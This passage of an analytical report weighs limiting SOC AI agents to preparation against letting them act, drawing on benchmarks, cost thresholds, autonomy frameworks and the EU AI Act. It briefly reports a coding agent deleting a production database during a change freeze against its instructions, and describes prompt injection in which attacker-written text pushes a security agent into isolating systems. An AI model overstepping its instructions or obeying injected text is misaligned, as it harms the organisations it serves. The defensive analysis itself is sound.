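Some systems avoid relying on a language model's judgement. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) trained a separate program to choose each investigative step from a short fixed list. The program can't give a verdict until at least two sources support it, and the language model only explains the result to the analyst. They tested the system on records from a real network attacked by a red team (people authorised to act as attackers). It caught 87% of the labelled attack events, and 91% of the events it flagged were attacks.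 These results are useful for assessing that design, but they aren't evidence that a language model can judge alerts.

### Analysts working with AI

When AI is limited to preparation, a person makes the final decision, so the most relevant test would give working analysts the same cases with and without AI. The available studies come close in different ways, but none does this.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain commands they had found in logs or to improve their writing, usually in one to three exchanges. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by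 CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers led the work, adds that analysts preferred to receive evidence and context.

The setup partly explains this result. The model had no connection to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so analysts could hardly have given it a whole case to decide. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them wrote many of the queries. The study is good evidence of what analysts wanted from a 2023 model, but the researchers didn't set out to measure whether the model's answers were right.

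Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, ran a controlled study in which 34 people judged phishing emails and 24 judged possible intrusions. Working with a language model, participants raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer of the intrusions. They also seemed to learn from it, since some of the benefit remained when they later worked alone. But the study was about helping non-experts. An experienced analyst has less to gain from an explanation of an intrusion and may lose time reading it.

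Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* between January 2025 and April 2026 valued language models for reports and for summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The interviewees also said their concern had shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. These are opinions, but they fit the ALERT-BENCH results, in which the agents' main fault was dismissing real attacks.

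### What a 98% agreement figure hides

Vendors and the trade press usually report a single number. An article on VentureBeat, a technology news site, says that AI triage in some deployments reached "over 98% agreement with human expert decisions" and saved more than 40 hours of manual work a week. It doesn't name the product or the experts, or say how many alerts the comparison covered and how many of those were attacks.

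The last omission matters most. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks, and a perfect analyst judges all of them. A system that calls every alert harmless agrees with her on the 9,900 harmless ones. It scores 99% and misses every attack. Compare it with two systems that each score 98%:

| System | Attacks missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
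| Calls everything harmless | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| System A | 5 | 195 | 98% |
| System B | 80 | 120 | 98% |

System A would be very useful and System B would be dangerous, yet they have the same agreement score, and the system that does nothing scores higher than either. When attacks are rare, agreement mostly measures how a system treats harmless alerts.

The same thing happens in real tests. The simplest agent in ALERT-BENCH was right on about 93% of alerts but dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. One part of the Jajodia benchmark has 30 false alarms and five attacks, so a model that missed one attack and got everything else right would score 97% despite missing a fifth of the attacks.

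Agreement also depends on whose judgement the vendor compared the AI with. If the comparison uses old dispositions from an overloaded SOC, some of them are wrong, and the AI is marked correct when it repeats an analyst's mistake. If the analysts saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, the figure partly measures how often they accepted it. A vendor can also raise the figure by leaving out alerts on which the AI was undecided. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* reports that practitioners complain about how current products handle these grey-area cases.

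### Figures to ask for

A buyer should ask for the following, separately for each type of alert:

- the number of alerts in the test and the number that were real attacks
- missed attacks, as a share of the real attacks
- false alarms, as a share of the harmless alerts
- the number of alerts on which the AI gave no verdict, and what happened to them
- who established the right answer, and whether they had already seen the AI's verdict
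- the model version, the test date and the logs the AI could search

Vendors may instead report precision, the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. Precision measured in one SOC doesn't apply to another, because it depends on how common attacks are. In ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of alerts came from the attack, the three-agent system had a precision of 95%. If it missed attacks and raised false alarms at the same rates in the SOC with 10,000 alerts, it would catch 97 attacks and raise about 116 false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 45% simply because attacks are rarer there.

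The VentureBeat article suggests automating phishing triage and a few other simple workflows first, then checking the AI against human decisions for 30 days. An organisation that limits AI to preparation can run this check before automating any dispositions, because people still make all of them. It needs to record the AI's proposal before the analyst decides, then compare the proposal with the decision. Thirty days may be enough for phishing, but rarer types of alert may include no real attack in that time, so the SOC could measure only the AI's false alarms and not how often it misses attacks.

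### How preparation goes wrong

Gaps in the logs cause some of the most serious errors. Mohsin and colleagues note that missing or inaccurate logs can hide an attacker's movement between machines, particularly logs from domain controllers, the servers that check sign-ins on a Windows network. An experienced analyst may know that one office's logs stopped arriving on Friday, while an AI searching those logs gets only an empty result.

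The agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. One agent, which chose each search based on the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Its dismissal rate for harmless alerts was almost the same whether or not the searches found anything. This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. But an empty result can also mean that the AI searched the wrong hour, or that nobody collects the log.

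In the finance employee's case, "no forwarding rule found" is reassuring only if the mailbox logs cover the time after the 9:40 sign-in. The summary should list the logs the AI searched and the period searched, and distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. The three-agent system records this distinction and treats an empty result as unresolved unless other evidence shows the activity was harmless.

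Other information never reaches the logs. For example, the IT team may have moved the company's remote-access service to a new data centre last night and announced it only in a staff email. Kaspersky says that SOCs rely heavily on such poorly documented knowledge and that it is very difficult to supply to an AI systematically. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* similarly blamed the limits of language models more on their own SOCs' lack of readiness than on the models. Connecting the AI to records of planned changes and account roles would help, if someone keeps them up to date.

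A better model can't fully make up for missing context. In ALERT-BENCH, three attack alerts came from log lines that were identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, and the three-agent system missed all three. A model needs information from outside such a line to tell an attack from routine activity.

Language models also invent details, which can lead an analyst to miss an attack. Suppose the summary says that a foreign sign-in came from the employee's registered laptop, but no log supports this. The analyst may well close the case, and the company misses the attack. The studies of triage don't report how often this happens. Kaspersky seems too relaxed in calling invented details "just a frustrating distraction" when people still approve the actions, and a serious danger only when the AI acts alone. A practical safeguard is to require each factual statement in the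 summary to link to the log entry behind it, so that the analyst can check the few statements her decision depends on.

Finally, an AI can settle on a wrong explanation early and interpret everything else to fit it. In one ALERT-BENCH case, an agent saw seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and concluded with 95% confidence that an attacker's script was responsible, but the activity was harmless. A second agent, which could see the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside connections, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same.

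Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Retries did help in Wu and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could retry up to twice. But the agent retried only after the scoring system had marked its answer wrong, and a live SOC has no such signal.

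Review by a separate agent worked better, though only against false alarms. The judging agent in the three-agent system overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but each concerned a harmless alert that the first agent wanted to escalate. It never reversed the first agent's dismissal of a real attack. On the 300-alert subset, the first agent working alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from how the first agent gathers and records evidence. These results give buyers little reason to expect a second AI reviewer to catch attacks that the first one missed.

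The missed attack in the second scenario shows why a human analyst needs access to the logs and time to run her own search before she accepts a proposal to close an alert. The first agent searched for a web address that the attacker had tried only once, and found only the original alert. The other two agents saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss it. An analyst who reads only the AI's case file sees no more than they did.

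## Deciding whether preparation is the right limit

Both AI agents and analysts get some verdicts wrong. Whether to limit an AI to preparation therefore depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, how much harm waiting for a person would do, and whether that person is likely to decide better. Supporters of the limit mainly worry about wrong containment, lost evidence, manipulation by attackers, and decisions for which nobody is accountable. These concerns are good reasons to restrict some actions, but none of them as easily justifies barring AI from every containment action and every disposition.

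### Wrong containment and lost evidence

Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* gives an invented example of mistaken containment. After an alert reports suspicious activity by an administrator's account, an AI agent disables the account, ends its sessions and quarantines two computers. But the account is a service account, which software uses to sign in to other software, and the agent has cut a connection through which the company earns revenue. The example is plausible because the alert didn't include the business fact that mattered. An agent can also repeat such a mistake hundreds of times in minutes, and each action may trigger playbooks that take further actions.

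An analyst could make the same mistake, though. If nobody recorded what the account is for, she would see the same alert and administrator rights, and her approval would only add delay. Review prevents a wrong containment when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, or has time to find it. Many wrong containments are also quick to reverse, since someone can reconnect a laptop in seconds. The Security Boulevard article accordingly reserves human approval for actions that could plausibly cause an outage, such as disabling a privileged account that touches production systems. It lists quarantining a single computer as often safe to automate, if the quarantine expires automatically.

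The article also warns that automated clean-up can overwrite traces that investigators, lawyers or insurers need later. But attackers can also erase evidence while a case waits for approval. The *Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to erase forensic evidence. Isolating a computer usually preserves more evidence than it destroys, because the machine keeps running and the intruder loses the connection. The risk to evidence is therefore a good reason to stop an AI from deleting files or ending processes by itself, but a weak reason to stop it from isolating machines.

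### Manipulation by attackers

A SOC agent reads emails, logs, tickets and web pages, and attackers wrote some of them. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online in November 2026 that an attacker who can get text in front of an agent can try to slip instructions into it or push it towards a particular action. The technique is called prompt injection. If the agent can isolate systems, an attacker may be able to take a payment server offline without breaking into it, by faking enough evidence for the agent to isolate it.

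Irrelevant details can mislead a model even without hidden instructions. Ghanem cites tests in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model and the task wasn't triage, so the rates don't carry over to current SOC agents, but attackers do choose the names of their files and devices.

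Limiting the agent to preparation removes only part of the risk from attackers who manipulate it, because its summary can still lead the analyst to isolate the payment server or close the alert on a real intrusion. Narrow permissions also remove part of the risk, without a full ban. If the agent may isolate only ordinary laptops, an attacker who deceives it can interrupt the work of a few employees. The risk of manipulation therefore weighs most against letting the agent take actions an attacker would want, including closing alerts and taking down important systems.

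### Someone who can answer for the decision

In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo, a vice-president at the security company BlueVoyant, recommends using AI for slow manual work "while keeping humans accountable for decisions and execution". He points out that a serious incident soon becomes a business matter, and someone has to weigh the interests of several departments and write reports that withstand scrutiny.

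Ghanem agrees that under present rules a person has to answer for what an AI does, but he doesn't think that person has to approve each action. In his view, accountability requires someone who decides what the system is for, answers for the results and can stop it. He describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acted against its instructions, but the chief executive of the company that made it publicly answered for the deletion.

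The company's remedies in that case partly support both sides. It separated development data from production data and improved its ability to undo changes, which makes independent action safer. It also added a planning-only mode in which the agent can't act, which amounts to limiting it to preparation.

Having a person approve each action doesn't guarantee accountability either. An analyst who approves a proposal she had no time to check is responsible for it on paper, but her approval added nothing to the decision. Accountability is a strong reason to have a named owner, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every laptop isolation.

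### Ghanem's five criteria

If the right limit differs between actions, an organisation needs a way to sort them. Ghanem uses five properties of an action:

- **Consequence** is how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers it the most important of the five.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available for the decision with the time that a competent person needs to review it. It is high when the review would take longer than the situation allows.
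- **Verifiability** is whether anything independent of the AI can check that the action is right.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defences themselves.

Verifiability needs the most care because vendors often offer a second AI model as the check. Ghanem would test that model with a ratio, $\rho$, which divides the share of the first model's errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If the checker misses 30% of the first model's errors but 10% of the planted ones, $\rho$ is 3, and the two models tend to fail on the same cases. A value near 1 suggests that the checker's errors are independent of the first model's. Fixed rules and formal proofs usually do better than a second model on the faults they cover, because they don't share a language model's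 error patterns.

His rule then gives the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4: the AI acts and people hear about it afterwards, if at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |
| L3: the AI acts within limits set in advance | The action is reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for review. An action that meets all the L4 conditions but one also qualifies |
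| L2: a person approves each action | Consequence is high or the action is hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review |
| L1: the AI only advises | The action is hard to verify, and either its consequence is high or attackers can influence it |

If an action is too urgent for review but falls outside the limits set in advance, the AI may not take it at all.

Disabling the finance employee's account is easy to reverse. If the intruder could copy the mailbox before an analyst finishes her review, it is also urgent, so it qualifies for L3. Isolating a production machine also qualifies if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. The framework therefore doesn't support limiting AI to preparation in every case, even though it limits AI to an advisory role for some decisions.

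The rows can conflict. Suppose a company has tested restoration on its payment server and an attack seems to be spreading fast, which points to L3. If nothing independent of the AI can confirm that the server is compromised, the high consequence of a mistake points to L1. Ghanem doesn't rank the rows, although he assigns L3 to this kind of action in his own example. A cautious owner would apply the lowest level that fits. The owner also has to decide what counts as "high" and "low". The framework is a reasoned proposal, and Ghanem ran no experiment to see whether SOCs that follow it lose less to attacks.

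### Deriving a level from risk, complexity and trust

Mohsin and colleagues calculate a level instead. In their formula, introduced earlier, higher complexity and risk lower autonomy, and higher trust raises it. Trust has a formula of its own:

$$T = \alpha_1 E + \alpha_2 P + \alpha_3 (1-U)$$

Here $E$ is how well the system explains itself, $P$ is its past performance and $U$ is its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. The result goes into the autonomy formula, and a table converts the score into a level.

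Take an agent that isolates servers, and suppose that $E$ is 0.8, $P$ is 0.9 and $U$ is 0.3. With equal weights, trust is 0.8. If the task has complexity 0.4 and risk 0.8, and the weights on complexity and risk are one half each, autonomy is

$$A = 1 - (0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8)(1 - 0.8) = 0.88$$

Level 3 covers scores of about 0.7 to 0.8 and Level 4 covers 0.9 to 1.0, so this action's score fits no level. If both weights are 1, which the paper allows, the score becomes 0.76 and the action falls in Level 3. With those weights, a task of maximum risk and complexity and no trust would score −1, although the scale is supposed to start at 0.

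The method is useful as a list of things to discuss, but its precision is misleading because nobody has shown how to measure the inputs or choose the weights. It also has no separate term for reversibility or urgency, so two equally risky actions get the same score even if one responds to an attack that will spread in four minutes and the other to an attack that will spread in four days. Ghanem's rule is cruder but more useful for setting a ceiling, because it identifies the property that prevents more autonomy. For example, if a server action is limited to L2 because restoration is untested, the team knows it needs to test restoration.

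### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting

A simple comparison of costs makes the trade-off more concrete. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack is real, $C$ the cost of containing something harmless, and $D$ the extra loss from waiting for a reviewer who then decides correctly. If the AI acts at once, the organisation pays $C$ whenever the alert was harmless, which costs $(1-p)C$ on average. If it waits, it pays $D$ whenever the attack was real, or $pD$ on average. Acting at once is cheaper when

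$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose that wrongly isolating a workstation costs $500 in lost work, and that waiting while a real attack spreads from it costs $20,000. Isolating it has the lower expected cost when the probability of an attack is above 500/20,500, or about 2.4%. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $400,000 in lost sales and waiting costs $100,000, the threshold is 80%. With these invented figures, an AI that is 50% sure of an attack should isolate the workstation immediately and leave the server to a person.

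Real reviewers make mistakes as well. Let $m$ be the chance that the reviewer dismisses a real attack, $M$ the loss when that happens, and $f$ the chance that she contains something harmless. Acting at once is then cheaper when

$$p > \frac{(1-f)C}{(1-f)C + (1-m)D + mM}$$

The table assumes that she dismisses 10% of real attacks and contains 5% of harmless cases.

| | Workstation | Payment server |
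|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrong containment ($C$) | $500 | $400,000 |
| Loss from waiting for a correct decision ($D$) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss if the reviewer dismisses a real attack ($M$) | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Threshold with a perfect reviewer | 2.4% | 80% |
| Threshold with this reviewer | 1.2% | 57% |

As long as dismissing an attack does more harm than responding late, an imperfect reviewer always lowers the confidence at which the AI should act without waiting, because review is less useful when the reviewer can be wrong. This makes little difference for the workstation but a large one for the server, where an AI that is 70% sure of an attack should wait for a perfect reviewer but not for this one.

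The result also depends on staffing, so the same action could reasonably have different limits during the day and at night. If nobody is on duty at night and the loss from waiting for a correct decision about the server rises to $1.6 million, the threshold with a perfect reviewer falls from 80% to 20%.

The weak point of the comparison is $p$. Suppose the AI reports a 90% chance that someone has compromised the payment server, but only 40% of the alerts it scores this way are real. Acting at once then costs $240,000 on average and waiting for the imperfect reviewer costs $128,000, so the AI's overconfidence leads to the more expensive choice. An organisation needs to check, on its own alerts, how often the AI has been right at each level of confidence. It also can't apply the threshold to raw alerts. In the SOC where about 0.01% of alerts corresponded to real attacks, the probability for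 a raw alert is far below even the 2.4% threshold for isolating a workstation. The evidence gathered for each alert has to raise that probability more than a hundredfold before isolation is justified.

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 100 attacks, about 45% of the alerts the three-agent system escalated would be real attacks. If that rate held, it would be more than high enough to justify isolating workstations, but too low to justify isolating the payment server.

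The expected-cost comparison also leaves out two dangers. It treats each mistake as separate, but one bad software update could make the AI isolate every laptop in the company on the same morning, which would do far more than $500 of damage per machine. An attacker who learns the threshold can also try to push the AI's estimate above it.

### The sums for closing an alert

The trade-off is different for dispositions. Closing an alert is never urgent, so an AI that closes alerts by itself saves the reviewer's time but doesn't stop an attack from spreading. If a review costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $200,000, automatic closure is cheaper than a reviewer who catches every attack only when the chance that the alert is a real attack is below 20/200,000, or 0.01%.

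This standard is demanding. At its measured error rates, the three-agent system would close about 9,787 of the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example, and about three of those (0.03%) would come from attacks. Reviewing all the closures would cost about $196,000, while three missed attacks would cost $600,000. Several alerts may belong to one attack, which would reduce the loss, but review would still cost less.

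The case for human review holds only if analysts have time to do it. In a SOC that ignores two thirds of its alerts, the alerts an AI would have closed may get no review at all. Letting the AI close alerts could then catch more attacks than limiting it to preparation, if this frees analysts to work on the alerts that most deserve their time. The owner should compare the AI with what the team actually does, not with the review that the policy describes.

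Ghanem's position on this point is unclear. He lists alert triage among the activities that are ready for higher autonomy. But his own rule would limit AI to advising on whether to close an alert, because closing a real one has high consequences and usually nothing independent can confirm that an alert was harmless.

### How fast attackers move

The loss from waiting depends on how far an attacker gets before someone decides. Several security companies published figures in 2026 on how quickly attackers move, mostly from attacks in 2025. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest (2026) measured the time from first access until the attacker moved to other systems, which CrowdStrike calls breakout time. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the time from first access to data theft in more than 750 cases. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports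 how quickly one criminal group passed its access to another in cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to spread | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | 48 minutes on average in 2024 |
| ReliaQuest | First access to spread | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest | 48 minutes on average in 2024 |
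| KBI.Media | First access to data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter of cases | 285 minutes a year earlier |
| Kutscher | First access to hand-off between groups | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022 |

The trend is probably real, since companies with different customers all found it. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* gives CrowdStrike's 2022 average as 84 minutes. But all four companies sell security products or services, and they saw only the attacks that reached them.

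The 22-second figure measures how quickly one group hands off access to another, not how quickly an intruder spreads. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the hand-off is almost immediate even if nobody uses the tools until later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first interactive activity. That group later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. An analyst with a prepared case could have isolated the first machine well within 70 minutes, if the infection had raised an alert and someone had looked at it.

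Other attacks leave much less time. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. If that group had made the 9:40 sign-in, it could have stolen the finance employee's data by 9:45.

*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attacker using an AI agent against an Argentine healthcare organisation. Twenty-nine seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, the agent switched tactics and targeted the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that attackers can sometimes crack. CrowdStrike could reconstruct the attack because the attacker had left the agent's files exposed online, so more careful attackers may behave differently.

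Speed isn't the only consideration, though. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. When a SOC discovers an intruder after four months, a ten-minute wait for approval will rarely matter, and a hasty containment may warn the intruder before the team knows which other machines he controls. Mandiant also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Sophos, in *Nowhere, man* (2026), similarly concludes that the hype about AI brought no major change for practical defence.

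### How long people take to respond

Measurements of human performance are much poorer. ReliaQuest, which sells security automation, says organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within 4 minutes, compared with 16 hours by hand. But its announcement describes the 16 hours as a maximum in one passage and an average in another. A year earlier, ReliaQuest put containment without automation at 6.3 hours. Analysts are unlikely to have become more than twice as slow in a year, so the company may have changed its method or its mix of cases.

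*The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* (Shuja, 2026) cites a survey of 739 security leaders in which teams took an average of 56 minutes to first act on an alert and about 70 minutes to investigate it fully. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, which suggests that many teams start work after the attacker has spread.

They cover the whole job and not just the approval, so they don't show that a preparation-only ceiling is too slow. Slankamenac says an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Under the ceiling, an AI can do that work as soon as the alert arrives, and the analyst only has to check the case and decide. This may take a few minutes if she is at her desk, but it may take hours if she is asleep or has forty other cases, however good the preparation is. None of these companies measured how long an analyst takes to approve a containment action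 that an AI has already prepared. An organisation choosing a ceiling needs that figure most, and can collect it by recording when the AI makes each proposal and when someone decides.

### Three positions on the limit

The positions differ mainly in who decides the fast cases and the costly ones.

| Decision | Firm cap | Limits set action by action | People removed from fast decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
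| Isolate one infected laptop | Person | AI, within limits | AI |
| Isolate a payment server | Person | Person, unless tests show that the AI can restore it safely | AI, within broad boundaries |
| Close a routine false alarm | Person | Depends on the evidence for that type of alert | AI |
| Change the limits themselves | Person | Person | Person |

Petrillo comes closest to supporting the firm cap. He argues that detection is noisy, that the relevant context is scattered across tools, and that AI can't by itself resolve problems such as months of missing logs. These are good arguments against handing the whole SOC to AI, which is what he opposes, but they don't show that an AI should be unable to isolate one laptop. He also accepts execution by the software if it remains "under human control", so he would presumably allow approve-to-execute.

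A firm cap has practical advantages that he doesn't mention. An organisation can explain it in a sentence and doesn't have to estimate probabilities or argue about which servers matter. If the AI has no permission to contain anything, an error in its judgement can't cause an outage without a person's involvement.

Supporters of the cap also argue, with good reason, that fast containment doesn't require an AI to decide anything. While the agent stays confined to preparation, an ordinary playbook can isolate any laptop that starts encrypting files in bulk, and text in an email can't change what the playbook does. But a playbook only covers what its author anticipated, so an attacking agent that changes tactics 29 seconds after being blocked may find a route that no playbook covers. How often this happens is a central uncertainty in the debate, and one well-documented campaign isn't enough to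 resolve it.

Scott Orton, chief executive of Owl Cyber Defense, argues in CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained* that people have to leave the "tactical security loop". He imagines an AI-driven attack that manipulates a city's water valves and pumps in milliseconds, while a human-run SOC might take hours to notice. In his view, an AI defence could cut off the affected parts of the network in seconds. People would set fixed boundaries around the AI and strictly control its connections to other systems, but it wouldn't need their approval for its countermeasures.

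Orton is right that approval is useless if it comes after the damage, but a water system is a poor example for his case. Cutting off part of a control network could itself interrupt the supply or leave operators unable to see the pumps, and nobody can undo a flood or a contaminated tank. Ghanem thinks that systems with physical effects need separate treatment because their actions often can't be reversed. He limits AI to an advisory role when it interprets odd behaviour in a control system where an attacker may have shaped what counts as normal.

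Shuja also favours high but not complete autonomy. He heads a company that sells a SOC platform, and his goal is an AI that resolves 70–90% of incidents without a person's approval or changes. In his design, the AI acts alone whenever its confidence is high. If the impact is also high, it notifies people and keeps an audit trail. For the payment server, this is sound only if "high confidence" means that the actual probability of an attack is above the threshold. Shuja acknowledges that attackers will target the AI's confidence estimates and that protecting those estimates is an unsolved research problem. He also says that, as of April 2026, no product had independent verification of high autonomy in production.

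The evidence best fits the middle position, at least for containment. Some attacks spread within minutes, so waiting for approval of low-impact, reversible steps is risky, but that speed doesn't reduce the harm of wrongly shutting down a payment server. A firm cap is still sensible for a SOC that has analysts on duty at all hours, doesn't know what its accounts are for, or hasn't tested whether it can undo the AI's actions. The cap is also easier to defend for closing alerts than for containment, provided people actually read the alerts.

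### The pre-authorised envelope

In the middle position, people decide earlier so that the AI can act quickly. An accountable person sets a pre-authorised envelope, which defines the actions the AI may take without asking and the bounds on them. The AI takes these actions immediately, and people check a sample afterwards. Any other action either needs approval or is off limits to the AI. Ghanem allows an action inside the envelope on the condition that the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate.

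The bounds keep a mistake small. The Security Boulevard article recommends limits on scope (which machines or accounts the AI may touch), on rate (how many actions it may take in an hour) and on duration (how long an action lasts unless someone extends it). An envelope for the sign-in alert might read as follows:

- The AI may disable an employee's account and end its sessions if an unknown device has signed in from abroad and set up forwarding to an outside address.
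- It may not touch service accounts, administrators, executives, or anyone running payroll that day.
- It may disable at most five accounts an hour.
- It must alert the analyst on duty at once, and the account comes back after 30 minutes unless she extends the block.

Bounds on the AI's actions change the cost comparison. Suppose the AI may isolate the payment server for only ten minutes, and this cuts the cost of a mistake from $400,000 to $50,000. With a perfect reviewer who decides within those ten minutes, the threshold falls from 80% to about 33%. The limit on accounts per hour restricts how many times a single error can be repeated across the company, a danger that the expected costs leave out.

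Automatic expiry limits the harm when the AI was wrong, but it also lets the intruder back in when the AI was right and nobody reviewed the block in time. A SOC with no night shift may prefer that blocks on ordinary employees last until morning, because an employee who can't read email at 3 a.m. loses little. Ending sessions without disabling the account is milder, because a genuine employee can sign in again, and the Security Boulevard article suggests it as a first action to automate. But an intruder who has the password and has registered his own device as the second factor can also sign in again, so in the finance employee's case it would only slow the intruder down.

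Someone also has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Slankamenac wants business leaders to say which processes must not be interrupted, and where the organisation can accept that "maybe one or two percent" of the AI's actions will need reversing by hand. For actions that do little harm when wrong, this may be stricter than it looks. If only 2% of an AI's workstation isolations are wrong, it is acting only when attacks are very likely. The invented costs above would justify isolating a workstation when the probability of an attack is just 2.4%, even though almost all isolations at that probability would be wrong. Few organisations would tolerate that many interruptions, and employees would soon lose patience with the security team. Still, an owner who insists on 98% accuracy for isolating a laptop is accepting slower responses to some real attacks, and should know how many.

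An envelope also depends on accurate records. In the Security Boulevard example, a rule barring the AI from service accounts would have prevented the outage only if someone had labelled the account correctly.

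## Where law, products and AI laboratories set the limit

An organisation's limit on AI depends on outside influences as well as its own costs and risks. Some laws restrict automated decisions, security products come with default limits, and surveys and AI companies' own practice affect what buyers regard as normal. Only the laws are binding, and none of the main ones requires an ordinary SOC to have a person close every alert or approve every isolation.

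### Whether the EU AI Act covers a SOC tool

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) is the law that comes closest to regulating this limit on AI's role. Its rules depend on the risk a system poses, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The organisation that uses the system must assign human oversight to competent people.

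Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Having a supervisor who can halt an AI working within preset limits could arguably meet its requirements. So even if a SOC tool counted as high-risk, the Act wouldn't by itself limit the tool to preparation.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring people and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and covers AI used as a safety component in those products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply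 by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

For critical infrastructure, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers only "safety components". *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories. These place AI used solely for cybersecurity outside the critical-infrastructure category, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the test is whether the AI directly reduces risks of physical harm to people or property.

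The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, includes a tool much like a SOC's. It monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, identifies suspicious activity and alerts security staff. The Commission says this tool is not high-risk, but the tool only raises alerts and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. If an agent could disconnect a control server, a mistake could leave operators unable to see part of the grid. The agent's provider could still argue that it serves only cybersecurity, but the Commission's example wouldn't settle whether it is high-risk.

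Two other examples on the same page are hard to reconcile. In one, an AI that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, while in the other, an AI that does the same with similar data is not high-risk if an operator checks the anomalies, because it merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Many real tools would fit both descriptions. An electricity company whose security tool also analyses operating data should take legal advice before it relies on the cybersecurity example.

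The Annex I route is less favourable to security tools. According to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the draft guidelines identify AI used for cybersecurity as potentially in scope. The assessment covers how much influence the AI has over a hazardous process and whether its failure could create or increase risks. The July regulation has since narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Building it into a regulated product isn't enough. This route hardly matters to a SOC that protects an office network, but it could matter to a manufacturer that builds intrusion detection into medical devices.

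One duty in the Act, Article 4, does apply to ordinary SOCs. It originally required every organisation that uses AI to ensure that its staff were AI-literate, but the July regulation softened this to taking measures that support their AI literacy. Teaching analysts how an AI investigator typically goes wrong, for example by treating an empty search result as a sign that nothing is wrong, would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

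### "Preparatory" has a narrower meaning in EU law

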